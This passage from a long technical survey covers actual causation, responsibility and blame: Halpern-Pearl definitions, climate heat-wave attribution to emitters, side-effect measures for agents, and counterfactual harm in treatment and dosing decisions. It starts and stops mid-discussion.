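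The law supplies norms too. Statutes set standards for seat belts, contracts set out what each party has to do, and courts ask what a reasonable person would have done. Suppose a passenger dies after a seat belt breaks in a crash. A substandard belt can count as a legal cause of the death, but if the belt met the standard and broke under extreme force, the legal cause is the circumstances of the accident. Norms also affect whether an earlier act still counts as a cause after someone else acts. If Anne negligently spills gasoline and Bob carelessly throws a cigarette into it, Anne's spill is a legal cause of the fire, but it isn't if Bob throws the cigarette maliciously.

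This reply works well for doctors and car makers, whose duties were on record before anything went wrong. It works less well for a new kind of agent, whose duties may be whatever its designer wrote down. Frequency and morality can also conflict, as when everyone in an office ignores the same safety rule. If people agree on the norms, they can use the definition to work out what follows, but it can't settle a dispute about the norms.

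Using normality to grade causes, rather than to exclude them, avoids some of the difficulty. Each cause is graded by the most normal situation that shows the outcome's dependence on it. *Appropriate Causal Models and the Stability of Causation* (Halpern, 2014) cites experiments suggesting that people focus on the cause with the highest grade. Under this grading, the other 99 doctors would remain causes, but very minor ones.

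### Counterexamples and extra variables

Critics have found many cases where the Halpern-Pearl definitions seem to give the wrong answer. Jonathan Livengood considers an election that A wins by 17 votes to 2 over B. Under the 2001 and 2005 versions, the 17 votes for A are causes of the victory and the 2 votes for B are not. If we add a third candidate, C, who gets no votes, the 2 votes for B also become causes of A's victory. This is because those versions let us suppose that eight of A's voters had chosen C, making the count 9–2–8. If one of B's voters then switched to C, A would no longer win outright. The 2015 version avoids this result because it doesn't let us move those eight votes.

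Halpern's main reply to such cases in 2014 was that the equations leave out something important about the story. Brad Weslake describes a lamp with three switches, each with three positions, -1, 0 and 1. The lamp lights if at least two switches are in the same position. Switch A is at 1 and the other two are at -1, so A seems irrelevant. But one could also say that the lamp lights if some position is empty. Position 0 is empty, and A is one of the switches that keep it empty. Both stories have the same equation for the lamp, yet A seems to be a cause only in the second. Adding variables for the mechanism, such as whether each position is empty, distinguishes the two stories.

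Halpern proved that if normality isn't taken into account, a modeler can keep adding variables, while preserving every relation in the original model, so that the same event switches between cause and non-cause infinitely often. This requires the new variables to take abnormal values. Under suitable assumptions about normality, an extra variable can turn a cause into a non-cause but can't turn it back into a cause.

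The 2015 version is also sensitive to the choice of variables. If we add a variable to the forest fire model for whether the match starts the fire without lightning, the equations have the same form as those for the rocks. The lightning then plays Suzy's role and is the only cause, although nothing about the fire has changed. If we instead use separate variables for lightning alone, match alone and both together, the lightning and the match are each a cause. Halpern regards this sensitivity as an advantage because the variables show which details we care about. But it also lets someone clear the arsonist by choosing which variables to include.

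In one of Hitchcock's examples, even the 2015 version must consider normality to get the right answer. The assassin now poisons the coffee, perhaps to make the bodyguard look good, but only because the bodyguard has added an antidote. If we hold the poison fixed and remove the antidote, the victim dies, so the antidote counts as a cause of survival, even though there would have been no poison without the bodyguard. Similarly, an agent whose single action both endangers a vase and protects it would get credit for saving the vase, whereas the inaction baseline would show no difference. Halpern rules out the antidote as a cause by treating a world with poison but no antidote as abnormal, since it contradicts the assassin's plan.

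### Degrees of responsibility and blame

Chockler and Halpern define an agent's degree of responsibility by how close the outcome came to depending on that agent, and they suggest that "degree of criticality" might have been a better name. A winning voter has degree 1 whether the count is 1–0 or 100–99, even though responsibility feels more diffuse in the larger election.

Suzy's degree depends on which situations we accept. If we hold BH at its actual value, the bottle depends on her without any other change, so her degree is 1. If we reject that situation because Billy never misses, we have to suppose that he didn't throw, which is one change, so her degree is 1/2. The agent that smashed the doomed vase likewise has a degree of 1 or 1/2, whereas the baseline gives it a penalty near zero.

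The degree of blame averages responsibility over what the agent thought possible. Suppose that, before throwing, Suzy considers four situations equally likely:

- Billy has already broken the bottle, so her responsibility would be 0.
- The two rocks will hit together, so it would be 1/2.
- Hers will hit first, so it would be 1.
- Billy won't throw, so it would be 1.

Her blame is (0 + 1/2 + 1 + 1)/4 = 5/8. The calculation allows for background change she can't predict, but it uses her own probabilities. So if a marksman in the firing squad wrongly feels certain that his rifle holds blanks, his blame is 0 even if he fires the fatal shot, unless the calculation uses what he should have known.

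The calculation can also use what people learn afterwards. Joe sprays his cornfield with insecticide, which raises the risk of catching a cold from 20% to 30%, and his neighbor Glenn catches one. Of every 30 people who catch a cold when Joe sprays, 20 would have caught it anyway, so Joe's blame is 1/3. If a cold costs $300, his share is $100, whereas the expected damage from spraying was $30 before anyone fell ill. The 1/3 is a probability of necessity, and it is correct only if spraying never protects anyone from a cold.

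American tort law often doesn't divide responsibility in this way. If Suzy's and Billy's rocks hit a $100 bottle together and Billy has no money, its owner can recover the full $100 from Suzy. Engineers have found more direct uses for dividing responsibility. *Causality and Responsibility for Formal Verification and Beyond* (Chockler, 2016) describes a system that must eventually grant every request and grants one request three times. The request would still be granted if any one of the three grants were removed, so under a but-for test none of them would seem to matter. Each has responsibility 1/3, so an engineer can see that all three contribute and that two are redundant.

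Responsibility can also mean the ability to have prevented an outcome. *On the Semantics of Primary Cause in Hybrid Dynamic Domains* (Khan, Mehmood and Zilles, 2026) distinguishes this strategic responsibility from responsibility for an actual causal contribution. If Suzy's only alternative was not to throw, she isn't strategically responsible for the bottle breaking, because it would have broken anyway. No single voter could have changed an 11–0 result, although any six together could have. An agent that could have lifted the vase off the belt is equally responsible whether it smashed the vase or watched it break. This approach easily handles omissions, but it can't distinguish breaking something from failing to save it. It also depends on what we assume about how other people act. In a 6–5 election, each winning voter could have prevented the result given how the others voted, but none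 could have guaranteed a different result whatever the others did.

### Causes in systems that keep changing

The bottle and forest examples need only a few variables. In *Efficient Discovery of Actual Causality in Stochastic Systems*, Rafieioskouei, Rogale and Bonakdarpour (2025) searched automatically for causes of failure in simulated machines whose behavior involves chance. They used a definition by the philosopher Luke Fenton-Glynn, who extended the Halpern-Pearl approach to probabilities. Under this definition, an event is a cause if the outcome is more probable with it than without it when chosen other facts are held fixed.

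One of the machines is Mountain Car, a standard test in which a car must climb out of a valley. In a simplified version, noise puts the car in one of two states with equal probability. The probability of passing through the slower state and then failing is 0.345, against 0.15 for failing by the other route, so the slower state counts as the cause. This example holds no other facts fixed, so it doesn't test preemption. The comparison also favors common states. Suppose the car entered some state 10% of the time and always failed from there, but failed only 20% of the time otherwise. The two probabilities would be 0.1 and 0.18, so that state would not count as a cause.

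The researchers also tested a lunar lander and an autopilot for an F-16 fighter jet. None of these simulations originally involved chance, so the researchers added random noise. To speed up the search, they grouped similar states and split the groups only when they found no cause. In an F-16 model with 13,842 states, this cut the search time from about 2 hours 40 minutes to under 7 minutes.

In one F-16 test, the aircraft had to climb from 1,000 to about 1,400 feet. The search identified a state at 1,293 feet from which failure was certain. Turbulence had helped to put the aircraft in that state, and it had gained height so quickly that the autopilot's sharp correction pushed it past the limit on negative g-force. Because the search describes the cause as an altitude, a speed and an angle, an engineer can see where the flight went wrong, but not how much of the failure to attribute to the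 autopilot rather than the turbulence.

Khan and colleagues consider quantities that change continuously between events. In their example, the core of a nuclear power plant starts at -50 degrees. A pipe ruptures at 5 seconds, and the temperature rises by 35 degrees per second. The cooling system fails at 15 seconds, and the rate increases to 100 degrees per second. Someone measures the radiation at 20 seconds, and the core passes the threshold of 1,000 degrees at 22 seconds. The measurement is the last event before the threshold, but it is irrelevant. Khan and colleagues first identify the condition that was driving the temperature when it crossed the threshold, which was the two faults together. The primary cause is the event that completed this condition, the failure of the cooling system.

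Preemption is unusual here because the backup cause can come first. In the example, if the cooling had worked, repairing the pipe at 26 seconds would have kept the core below 1,000 degrees. Without that repair, the ruptured pipe alone would have brought the core to 1,000 degrees at 35 seconds, so the cooling failure would fail the but-for test. Khan and colleagues therefore replace both the cause and any preempted contributors with no-ops. If the outcome then doesn't occur, or the remaining events become impossible, the cause passes their modified test.

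They also prove that some outcomes have no primary cause. Suppose the pipe had already ruptured when the record began and the cooling worked throughout. The core would reach 1,000 degrees after 30 seconds, and an operator who only measured the radiation during that time would not be the cause. This is the right way to treat background change if the operator's only job was to measure. But only recorded actions can be causes in this framework, so an operator who was supposed to repair the pipe and didn't would not count as a cause either.

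## Heat waves in a warming climate: estimating the probability that an actor was the cause

Applying Halpern's definition requires knowing how an outcome came about, such as whose rock hit the bottle, and nobody knows this about a heat wave. Chance alone can produce extreme heat, greenhouse gases make it more likely, and both act through the same weather. Climate scientists therefore estimate the probability that a heat wave would not have occurred without human emissions.

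### Comparing two climates

In *Human Contribution to the European Heatwave of 2003*, one of the first studies of this kind, Stott, Stone and Allen (2004) chose a threshold of 1.6 °C above average for the mean summer temperature over a large part of Europe. The summer of 2003 was the only one since 1851 to exceed it. They then compared climate simulations that included human influences, such as greenhouse gases, with simulations that left them out.

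Let p₁ be the probability that a summer exceeds the threshold with human influence, and p₀ the probability without it. The fraction of attributable risk is

FAR = 1 − p₀/p₁

*Attribution of singular weather events to climate change*, in the Encyclopedia of the Environment, gives a central estimate that human influence had made such a summer four times as likely, with a range from 2 to 10. If p₀ is 1 in 1,000, then p₁ is 4 in 1,000 and the FAR is 1 − 1/4 = 0.75. In their main claim, Stott and colleagues were more cautious, saying with more than 90% confidence that human influence had at least doubled the risk, which means a FAR of at least 0.5.

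They did not claim that emissions had caused the 2003 heat wave. Inkstain's blog post *European Heat Wave* (2004) quotes them as calling this an "ill-posed question" if it means causation in a simple deterministic sense, because almost any such event could have occurred by chance in an unmodified climate. The *Fourth Assessment Report* (2007) of the IPCC, the United Nations' climate science panel, likewise states that scientists might attribute a change in the probability of extreme events to outside influences, but not an individual event. The question about 2003 can still be answered, but because of the role of chance, the answer has to be a probability.

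### Necessary and sufficient causes

Judea Pearl had already defined the probabilities this requires. Let X be 1 if the suspected cause is present and 0 if it is absent, and let Y be 1 if the outcome occurs. Y₁ is the outcome as it would be with the cause, and Y₀ the outcome as it would be without it. Tian and Pearl (2013), in *Probabilities of Causation*, work with three quantities:

- The probability of necessity, PN = P(Y₀ = 0 | X = 1, Y = 1). The cause and the outcome both occurred, and PN is the probability that the outcome would not have occurred without the cause.
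- The probability of sufficiency, PS = P(Y₁ = 1 | X = 0, Y = 0). Neither occurred, and PS is the probability that the cause would have produced the outcome.
- The probability of necessity and sufficiency, PNS = P(Y₀ = 0, Y₁ = 1). This is the probability, before anyone knows what happened, that the outcome would occur with the cause but not without it.

The probability of necessity (PN) extends the but-for test to cases where the exogenous variables are unknown. It is the probability that the actual values of those variables are ones for which the outcome would not have happened without the actor's action.

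*Causal counterfactual theory for the attribution of weather and climate-related events* (Hannart, Pearl and colleagues, 2015) illustrates the difference between the probability of necessary causation (PN) and the probability of sufficient causation (PS) with a man who fires a gun in a seemingly deserted public place and injures somebody a kilometer away. PN is close to 1, because the victim would have been unhurt if the man had not fired, but PS is close to 0, because a shot like that almost never hits anyone. A court deciding whether he injured the victim needs PN, while a government estimating the cost of continued emissions needs PS, because it wants to know whether those emissions will keep producing heat waves.

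Hannart and colleagues then returned to the summer of 2003. They took an example in which such a summer comes once in 1,250 years without human emissions and once in 125 years with them, so p₀ = 0.0008 and p₁ = 0.008. Under two assumptions, PN equals the FAR, and PS has a similar formula:

PN = 1 − p₀/p₁ = 0.9

PS = 1 − (1 − p₁)/(1 − p₀) ≈ 0.007

Emissions were therefore very likely a necessary cause of the heat wave, but almost certainly not a sufficient one. The 0.9 is only illustrative, because Hannart and colleagues chose the two figures from wide ranges of estimates. Stott and colleagues' central estimate would give 0.75.

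The answer also depends on how we define the event. If the event is "at least one such summer in 200 years" instead of "such a summer in 2003", p₀ rises to about 0.15 and p₁ to about 0.80. PN and PS are then both around 0.8, so emissions are likely to be both a necessary and a sufficient cause. This calculation treats the climate as constant over the 200 years, which Hannart and colleagues call unrealistic. Allowing for gradual warming could lower PS considerably.

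### When the attributable fraction equals the probability of necessity

The first of the two assumptions is exogeneity, which requires that nothing influence both whether the cause is present and whether the outcome occurs. Climate simulations satisfy this because researchers set the emissions themselves, but ordinary records often don't. Suppose a shop uses its robot only on busy days, and a vase breaks on 20% of those days but on only 5% of quiet days. Comparing the two gives a FAR of 1 − 5/20 = 0.75, which is too high because crowds also break vases. If a trial shows that a vase would break on 15% of busy days without the robot, the correct figure is 1 − 15/20 = 0.25.

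The second assumption is monotonicity, which means that the cause never prevents the outcome. In 10,000 summers with the probabilities from Hannart and colleagues' example, extreme heat would occur in 80 with emissions and in 8 without. The assumption matters because these totals, like the aspirin figures, don't show how many of the 8 summers are also among the 80. The table gives the two extremes.

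| | Heat either way | Heat only with emissions | Heat only without emissions | PN |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Emissions never prevent extreme heat | 8 | 72 | 0 | 72/80 = 0.9 |
| Emissions prevent it in all 8 summers | 0 | 80 | 8 | 80/80 = 1 |

Without monotonicity, then, PN could be anything from 0.9 to 1. Tian and Pearl prove the general result for any exogenous cause:

max(0, p₁ − p₀)/p₁ ≤ PN ≤ min(p₁, 1 − p₀)/p₁

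These bounds are sharp, meaning nobody can narrow them without more data or stronger assumptions. When the cause raises the risk, the lower bound is the FAR. Tian and Pearl consider "attributable fraction" a misnomer because the number only compares two frequencies. It measures attribution only if the causal assumptions hold, and researchers rarely state them.

Courts have often held a defendant responsible if exposure more than doubled the risk. By the bounds, if p₁ is more than twice p₀ and there is no confounding, PN must be above 0.5, so the defendant more probably than not caused the harm. But PN can also be above 0.5 when exposure less than doubles the risk. If exposure multiplies the risk of a rare disease by 1.5, PN is somewhere between 1/3 and 1, so a claimant who loses under the rule may still be more likely than not to be right.

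Hannart and colleagues think monotonicity is realistic for many kinds of weather event. It fails only if there are conditions in which a heat wave would occur without emissions but adding emissions, with everything else the same, would prevent it. But the atmosphere is chaotic, so adding emissions changes other things too, and a spell of still, hot air that forms in one world may never form in the other. This hardly matters for an event as rare as the 2003 heat wave, because PN is at least 0.9 whatever the overlap between the conditions that produce such a heat wave with emissions and those that produce one without.

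### Dividing a heat wave among producers

So far the suspected cause has been human influence as a whole. *Systematic attribution of heatwaves to the emissions of carbon majors* (Quilcaille, Gudmundsson and colleagues, 2025) applied event attribution to 180 "carbon majors", the largest producers of fossil fuels and cement. They include companies such as ExxonMobil and Saudi Aramco, and national industries such as Chinese coal.

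The researchers started with 226 heat waves from 2000 to 2023 listed in EM-DAT, an international disaster database. For each one, they used observations and climate models to fit a statistical distribution of local temperatures that shifts as the planet warms. This gave them the probability of heat at least as intense as the heat wave, at the global temperature of that year and at the average global temperature for 1850–1900. They kept 213 heat waves after dropping nine that the distribution didn't fit, three for which global temperature did not clearly help to predict local temperature, and one for which the producers' contributions didn't add up.

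Next, they ran a simplified climate model, OSCAR, with all emissions and then without the carbon dioxide and methane from one producer at a time. The difference between the runs is that producer's contribution to global warming, which they converted into a contribution to each heat wave. The comparison with 1850–1900 is a starting-state baseline, so it also counts any natural warming since then. The producers' shares don't include it, because they were calculated by removing only the producers' own emissions.

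Climate change made all 213 heat waves hotter and more likely. The median heat wave of 2000–2009 was about 20 times as likely as it would have been in 1850–1900, and that of 2010–2019 about 200 times. The effect was weakest for a heat wave in India in May 2006, which became 22% more likely. The researchers estimate that the planet had warmed by about 1.30 °C by 2023, that the carbon majors caused 0.67 °C of this, and that the 14 largest carbon majors caused half of that 0.67 °C. The carbon majors also account for about half of the increase in the heat waves' intensity.

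The increase in probability is harder to divide among producers because it isn't proportional to warming. To calculate each producer's contribution, Quilcaille and colleagues average how far the probability falls when they remove the producer from the actual world and how far it rises when they add the producer to a world without the other contributors. For the forest fire, where either the lightning or the match would have been enough, this method assigns half to each.

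To see what the average means, suppose there are two equal producers and that, in a million summers, extreme heat occurs once with neither, 10 times with either one alone and 10,000 times with both.

- Removing one producer lowers the count from 10,000 to 10, a difference of 9,990.
- Adding one producer to a world with neither raises the count from 1 to 10, a difference of 9.
- The average is 4,999.5. The two producers' contributions add up to 9,999, which is exactly the total increase.

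Quilcaille and colleagues express a contribution as a multiplier by dividing it by the preindustrial probability and adding 1. In this example, each producer's multiplier is about 5,000, although that producer alone would have made extreme heat only 10 times as likely.

Quilcaille and colleagues estimate that the former Soviet Union, the largest emitter, made 53 heat waves at least 10,000 times as likely, and that Elgaugol, the smallest, did the same for 16. They take this to mean that a single producer's emissions would have been enough to make these heat waves possible, but the multiplier doesn't establish that, because most of it can come from removing the producer from a world that others have already warmed. The multipliers are also large because the preindustrial probabilities are close to zero, so dividing even a small contribution by them gives a huge result.

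A producer's emissions can make a heat wave far more likely while making it only slightly hotter. Carbon Brief's *Study links world's top oil and gas firms to 200 more intense* reports that Saudi Aramco's emissions made 51 heat waves at least 10,000 times as likely but made the 213 heat waves only 0.04 °C hotter on average. Both figures can be correct because a heat wave counts as having occurred only if it reaches at least the temperature actually recorded. One that was 0.04 °C cooler would not count, though people would hardly have noticed the difference. The change in intensity is therefore a better guide to how much one producer added to what people experienced.

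The large multipliers are also very uncertain. Climate change as a whole made an estimated 55 of the heat waves at least 10,000 times as likely, but the 95% confidence interval runs from 7 to 158 heat waves. Scientific American's *Big Oil's Emissions Caused about 25 Percent of Heat Waves since 2000* reports that ExxonMobil's emissions made the 2021 Pacific Northwest heat wave more than 10,000 times as likely by the central estimate, but 19% more likely by the lower bound.

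The data also include few heat waves from Africa, Latin America and the Caribbean, only nine of the 226, although these regions suffer extreme heat too. In Science Media Centre Spain's *A study estimates that companies with the highest carbon emissions contributed 50%* (2025), the climate scientist Esteban Rodríguez Guisado considers this poor documentation a more important limitation than the uncertainty in the emissions data. Burning fossil fuels also releases particles that partly offset the warming. Quilcaille and colleagues estimate this offset at about 10% for the whole sector but could not divide it among producers.

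People also disagree about whom to hold responsible. The study assigns producers the emissions from the full life of their products, including fuel their customers burned. Scientific American points out that governments permit and often subsidize these companies. Jessica Wentz, a legal scholar at Columbia University, says most active US lawsuits are based on the claim that the companies misled the public about the dangers, much as tobacco companies did. One county in Oregon is seeking $52 billion over the 2021 heat wave.

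The calculation also leaves out anyone who would have replaced the missing producer. If one oil company had never existed, its competitors would probably have sold some of the same oil, so those emissions would have been background change, but the calculation still attributes them to the company. This may be correct if the question is whether the company caused some of the warming because, like Suzy, it may be an actual cause of something others would have brought about in its place. If the question is how much difference the company made to the climate, the calculation overstates the answer.

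### A visitor, a vase and equal rates

With heat waves, the gap between p₁ and p₀ is often large enough to support a conclusion, but an agent's effects can be harder to detect. Krakovna and colleagues describe an agent that stands in a room doing nothing. A visitor comes in and knocks over a vase 10% of the time.

Suppose the agent now performs a task during each visit, and the vase still breaks 10% of the time. The FAR is 1 − 0.1/0.1 = 0, which seems to clear the agent. But the bounds on PN are

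max(0, 0.1 − 0.1)/0.1 = 0 and min(0.1, 0.9)/0.1 = 1

so they exclude nothing. The table shows two agents that fit the same rates over 100 visits.

| What happens to the vase | Visits with agent A | Visits with agent B |
|---|---|---|
| Breaks whether or not the agent acts | 10 | 0 |
| Breaks only if the agent acts | 0 | 10 |
| Breaks only if the agent does nothing | 0 | 10 |
| Survives either way | 90 | 80 |
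| PN for each breakage when the agent acts | 0 | 1 |

Agent A has no effect on the vase. Agent B catches it every time the visitor knocks it over, and breaks it on ten other visits. Comparing distributions of outcomes, as in SafeLife, would not distinguish the two agents.

Assuming monotonicity would rule out agent B and bring PN down to 0. But the assumption is much harder to justify here than for greenhouse gases, because an agent that can break a vase can often save one too. It amounts to assuming that the agent never interferes with the visitor, and whether the agent does so may be what the designer wants to find out.

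In *Probabilities of Causation in Nondeterministic Causal Models*, Watson and Beckers (2026) consider the case where some of the chance is irreducible, meaning that no hidden fact determines what would have happened. If there are no hidden variables at all, PN is 1 − p₀, which is 0.9 for the vase, because if the agent had done nothing, the visit would have been a new draw with a 90% chance of leaving the vase whole.

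This formula doesn't include p₁, so it gives 0.9 even though acting leaves the overall risk unchanged. That is reasonable if the outcome of each visit is a new random draw, but misleading if it depends on something the agent doesn't affect, such as whether the visitor is carrying a large bag.

Watson and Beckers also propose a weaker version of monotonicity, in which the cause may sometimes prevent the outcome by chance but must not make it less likely in any background situation. With equal rates of 10%, this narrows the range for PN only slightly, to between 0 and 0.9. PN is 0 if background conditions determine every outcome, and 0.9 if every visit carries the same irreducible risk. Agent B violates even this assumption, because it makes breakage less likely whenever the visitor bumps into the vase.

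### Replaying a visit with the same random numbers

Krakovna and colleagues want an agent that leaves the visitor alone in the 10% of cases where the visitor would break the vase, and doesn't break the vase itself in the other 90%. An average over all visits doesn't show which case the agent is in, so they suggest comparing its behavior with what would have happened on that same visit. In a simulator, this means running the visit twice with the same random seed, once with the agent acting and once with it doing nothing.

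A seed is a number from which a program generates a fixed sequence of random-looking numbers. Suppose the simulated visitor knocks over the vase whenever a number U, drawn between 0 and 1, is below 0.1. If both runs use the same U and the vase breaks in both, the breakage is background change. If it breaks only when the agent acts, the agent caused the breakage, and if it breaks only when the agent does nothing, the agent prevented it. By repeating this with many seeds, the designer can fill in the table above and tell agent A from agent B.

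Reusing the seed alone is not enough. Suppose the sequence begins 0.62, 0.07. If the agent does nothing, the visitor gets 0.62 and the vase survives. If the agent acts, the program may use 0.62 to set how firmly the agent grips its duster, so the visitor gets 0.07 and knocks over the vase. The agent appears to have caused the breakage, though it only used up a random number.

*Realizing Common Random Numbers* (Buffalo, Pearson and Klein, 2026) describes the same problem in simulated epidemics. If the program draws a random number to check whether each dose of a placebo vaccine worked, every later event gets a different number than in the run without the vaccine. People then catch the disease or recover at different times, even though the placebo protected no one.

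In *Noise-free comparison of stochastic agent-based simulations using common random numbers*, Klein, Abeysuriya and colleagues (2024) calculate each random number from the seed and a label for the event, such as "person 12 meets person 40 on day 3". The event then gets the same number in both runs, whatever happened before it. They found that this could reduce the number of simulations needed for a given precision more than tenfold in some applications. In SafeLife, the method would remove the noise that gives an agent a score of about 0.1 for doing nothing, because both runs would be identical.

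Some events in one run have no counterpart in the other. If a vaccine saves someone who later has children, the children's illnesses can't be matched to anything in the run where the parent died. The result also depends on the causal model, as with the cup and the lorry, and here the programmer writes that model. Suppose the vase breaks when U is below 0.1 if the agent does nothing, but when U is above 0.9 if it acts. The vase still breaks 10% of the time either way, but never in both runs for the same U, so every breakage in the run where the agent acts is attributed to the agent.

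Nobody can replay a real visit with the same random seed, and Krakovna and colleagues find it unclear how to apply their proposal outside simulations. An investigator can still look for evidence about what happened on a particular visit. A video of the visitor's bag hitting the vase while the agent was across the room would be strong evidence against the agent being the cause, which comparing breakage rates could not provide.

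## A patient who may recover or die untreated: harm, default care and shared decisions

A patient who dies after treatment may have died of the treatment or of the disease, and nobody can observe the same illness without the treatment to find out. *Counterfactual harm* (Richens, Beard and Thompson, 2022) proposes a measure that separates deaths caused by treatment from deaths caused by disease, so that automated systems can take the difference into account.

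The main example Richens and colleagues use is a disease that kills half of all untreated patients. Treatment 1 cures 60% of patients and has no effect on the rest, half of whom then die. Treatment 2 cures 80% and kills the other 20%. Both treatments have an 80% survival rate, but Richens and colleagues say that doctors systematically prefer Treatment 1, because every patient who dies after it would also have died untreated.

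The causal model gives each patient three independent hidden traits. Half of patients are robust, meaning that they would recover untreated. 40% are resistant to Treatment 1, and 20% are allergic to Treatment 2. Patients who receive Treatment 1 die only if they are resistant and not robust, and they would have died anyway. Treatment 2 kills every allergic patient, robust or not. Of 100 patients who receive it, 20 die, and 10 of those would have lived without treatment.

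### Harm relative to a default action

Richens and colleagues start from a common philosophical account, in which an action harms someone if that person would have been better off without it. They replace "without it" with a default action, which can be doing nothing but can also be a placebo or standard care. Leaving out background information about the patient, the harm done by action a, after outcome y, is

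h(a, y) = Σ P(Y_ā = y* | a, y) · max(0, U(ā, y*) − U(a, y))

Here ā is the default action, Y_ā is the outcome it would have produced, and U is the patient's utility, a number for how good an action and its outcome are for the patient. The sum runs over every outcome y* the default might have produced. Taking the maximum with zero means that only cases where the default would have been better count as harm. Benefit has the same formula with the two utilities swapped.

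If survival is worth 1 and death 0, the expected harm is the probability that a patient dies under the treatment and would have lived under the default. With no treatment as the default, the expected harm is 0 for Treatment 1 and 0.1 for Treatment 2. The expected benefits are 0.3 and 0.4, so benefit minus harm is 0.3 for both, which is how much each treatment raises the survival rate. Richens and colleagues prove that the gain in expected utility over the default always equals expected benefit minus expected harm. An agent that maximizes expected utility will therefore accept any amount of extra harm if it comes with an equal amount of extra benefit.

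For a patient who has died after Treatment 2, the probability of necessity is 0.1/0.2 = 0.5. As with the aspirin, a trial alone could not have given us this number. Its death rates would be consistent with anywhere from 0 to 20 harmed patients in every 100. The figure of 10 comes from assuming that the allergy and robustness are independent.

To make an agent avoid harm, Richens and colleagues subtract it from the utility with a weight λ, which they call harm aversion:

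V = U − λh

Any positive λ makes Treatment 1 the better choice. Penalizing harm differs from ordinary caution about risk, as another example in the paper shows. Alice has invested $80 and expects a return of $100, with a standard deviation of $100. Her AI assistant can multiply the investment by up to 20, make a clever trade that adds $10 for certain, or cancel the investment and return the $80. An assistant that maximizes the expected return multiplies the investment by 20. One that also subtracts a penalty for variance never takes the free $10. It enlarges the investment if the penalty is small and cancels it if the penalty is larger, because the penalty includes the market's ups and downs, which the assistant did not cause. The gridworld agents took the sushi because of the same mistake. An assistant that subtracts harm, with the untouched investment as the default, never cancels. It takes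 the free $10 if λ is above about 12 and otherwise multiplies the investment by 20.

### Why rewards for outcomes are not enough

Giving deaths after Treatment 2 a lower score than deaths after Treatment 1 would make the agent choose Treatment 1, as doctors do, without using counterfactuals, but only works while the treatments keep their current effects. Suppose they exchange effects, so that Treatment 1 now cures 80% and kills 20%, while Treatment 2 cures 60% and does nothing for the rest. Each still has a survival rate of 80%, so an agent that scores only treatments and outcomes can't detect the change. It keeps choosing Treatment 1, which now kills patients who would have lived. More training wouldn't help, because the new data look just like the old.

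Richens and colleagues prove a general version of this. They call an action strictly harmful if some other action has at least as much expected utility and less expected harm. A factual objective is any score that depends only on the circumstances, the action and the outcome, including the rewards used in standard machine learning. For every factual objective, some change in how actions lead to outcomes would make a policy that is best by that objective strictly harmful, even if the agent retrains. The theorem requires a default action and at least two others, and no action may be so good or bad in itself that its outcome is irrelevant. An objective that subtracts harm from utility, with any positive weight λ, never makes a strictly harmful action the best one.

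The theorem proves only that a damaging change exists, not that one is likely. The comparison also somewhat favors the counterfactual agent by assuming it has the correct causal model after the change. If it kept the old model when the treatments exchanged effects, it would make the same mistake as the other agent, and the outcome data would not reveal it. Knowledge of how each treatment works protects patients, but it has to come from a source other than the outcome data, such as tests for the allergy.

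### A slightly lower dose

Richens and colleagues tried their measure on the antipsychotic aripiprazole. They used a published statistical model, fitted to data from randomized trials, that predicts how much a daily dose reduces the severity of a patient's symptoms. The default was a dose of zero, so a patient is harmed if their symptoms improve less than they would have without the drug.

The dose with the greatest average effect was 19.3 mg a day. With λ at 100, the best dose fell to 17.3 mg. Near the top of the curve, a little extra improvement brings a lot of extra harm. Accepting 0.2% less average improvement halves the expected harm, and accepting 2% less cuts it by 90%.

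These results were calculated from a model, not observed in patients who took the lower dose. They also assume that the random terms describing a patient's response would have had the same values at a dose of zero, which trials can't check. Utility in this experiment is symptom relief alone, so the drug's side effects don't count as harm. Still, the experiment shows that a system that considers only average effects can pass over a dose that is nearly as effective and, by the model's calculations, much less harmful.

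### Harm as the cause of a bad outcome

Ten of the 20 patients who die after Treatment 2 are allergic but not robust. The drug kills them, but the disease would have killed them if the doctor had given them nothing. By the formula above, the treatment did not harm them. This is another case of preemption, with the drug in Suzy's role and the disease in Billy's.

Beckers, Chockler and Halpern (2022), in *A Causal Analysis of Harm*, therefore build harm on Halpern's definition of actual cause instead of the but-for test. They also replace the default action with a default utility d, a level of well-being that the person could reasonably expect. An action harms someone if it meets two conditions:

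- The actual outcome has a lower utility than d.
- The action, rather than some alternative, is an actual cause of that outcome rather than a better one.

They add a third condition for what they call strict harm: the alternative would not in fact have led to something worse. Their example is a self-driving car that finds a stationary car in its path. The driver, Bob, would need 10 seconds to take over, but the crash is 8 seconds away. The car steers into the safety fence, injuring Bob less severely than the collision would have. If the only alternative was to do nothing, the car harmed Bob but did not strictly harm him, and the manufacturer can argue that it was justified. Bob says that with a warning he could have swerved around the obstacle. If the model includes warning him as an option, and he is right about his driving, the car strictly harmed him. Bob and the manufacturer disagree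 about whether these assumptions hold, and the definition doesn't settle that.

A companion paper, *Quantifying Harm* (Beckers, Chockler and Halpern, 2022), sets the amount of harm at max(0, min(d, u′) − u), where d is the default utility, u is the utility of the actual outcome and u′ is the utility of the better outcome under an alternative. If several alternatives qualify, the largest amount counts. With a cure as the default, all 20 deaths after Treatment 2 count as harm, because the drug caused them. Of the 20 patients who die after Treatment 1, 16 were also harmed, because they would have survived Treatment 2. The other four were also allergic to Treatment 2, and nothing the doctor could have given them would have worked.

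Richens and colleagues reply that being an actual cause of a bad outcome is not enough for harm. They describe a soldier who is drowning in a river while his officer stands on the bank. One enemy sharpshooter will shoot the soldier if the officer attempts a rescue, and a second will shoot him if the officer doesn't. The officer doesn't attempt a rescue, and the second sharpshooter kills the soldier.

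If a rescue is the default action, the officer did no harm, because the soldier would have died whatever the officer chose. Halpern's definition, however, lets us hold fixed that the first sharpshooter did not fire. If we then imagine a rescue, the second sharpshooter doesn't fire either, and the soldier lives. The officer's inaction is therefore an actual cause of the death. The default utility must be higher than the utility of being dead, or the sharpshooter who fired would have done no harm. The definition therefore implies that the officer harmed the soldier too, which seems wrong. Halpern and Hitchcock's ranking of worlds by normality might avoid this result, since it is abnormal for a sharpshooter to ignore the rescue he is waiting for, but the definition of harm doesn't use that ranking.

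The but-for version needs its own repair for the allergic patients who would have died anyway. Richens and colleagues let the investigator measure harm along chosen causal paths only, for instance by ignoring that the drug stopped the disease from killing the patient. Beckers and colleagues object that this gives the investigator too much freedom, because the definition never specifies which paths to choose. Richens and colleagues answer that the investigator has to state whether the question is about the drug's direct or overall effect, and that these are different kinds of harm.

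The causal definition is also harder to apply. It requires a search through alternatives and sets of facts to hold fixed, which quickly becomes infeasible as the number of variables grows. Beckers and colleagues expect most real disputes to involve few variables, but Richens and colleagues point out that the definition can't be applied even to their dosing model, in which the dose can take any value.

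### Who chooses the default

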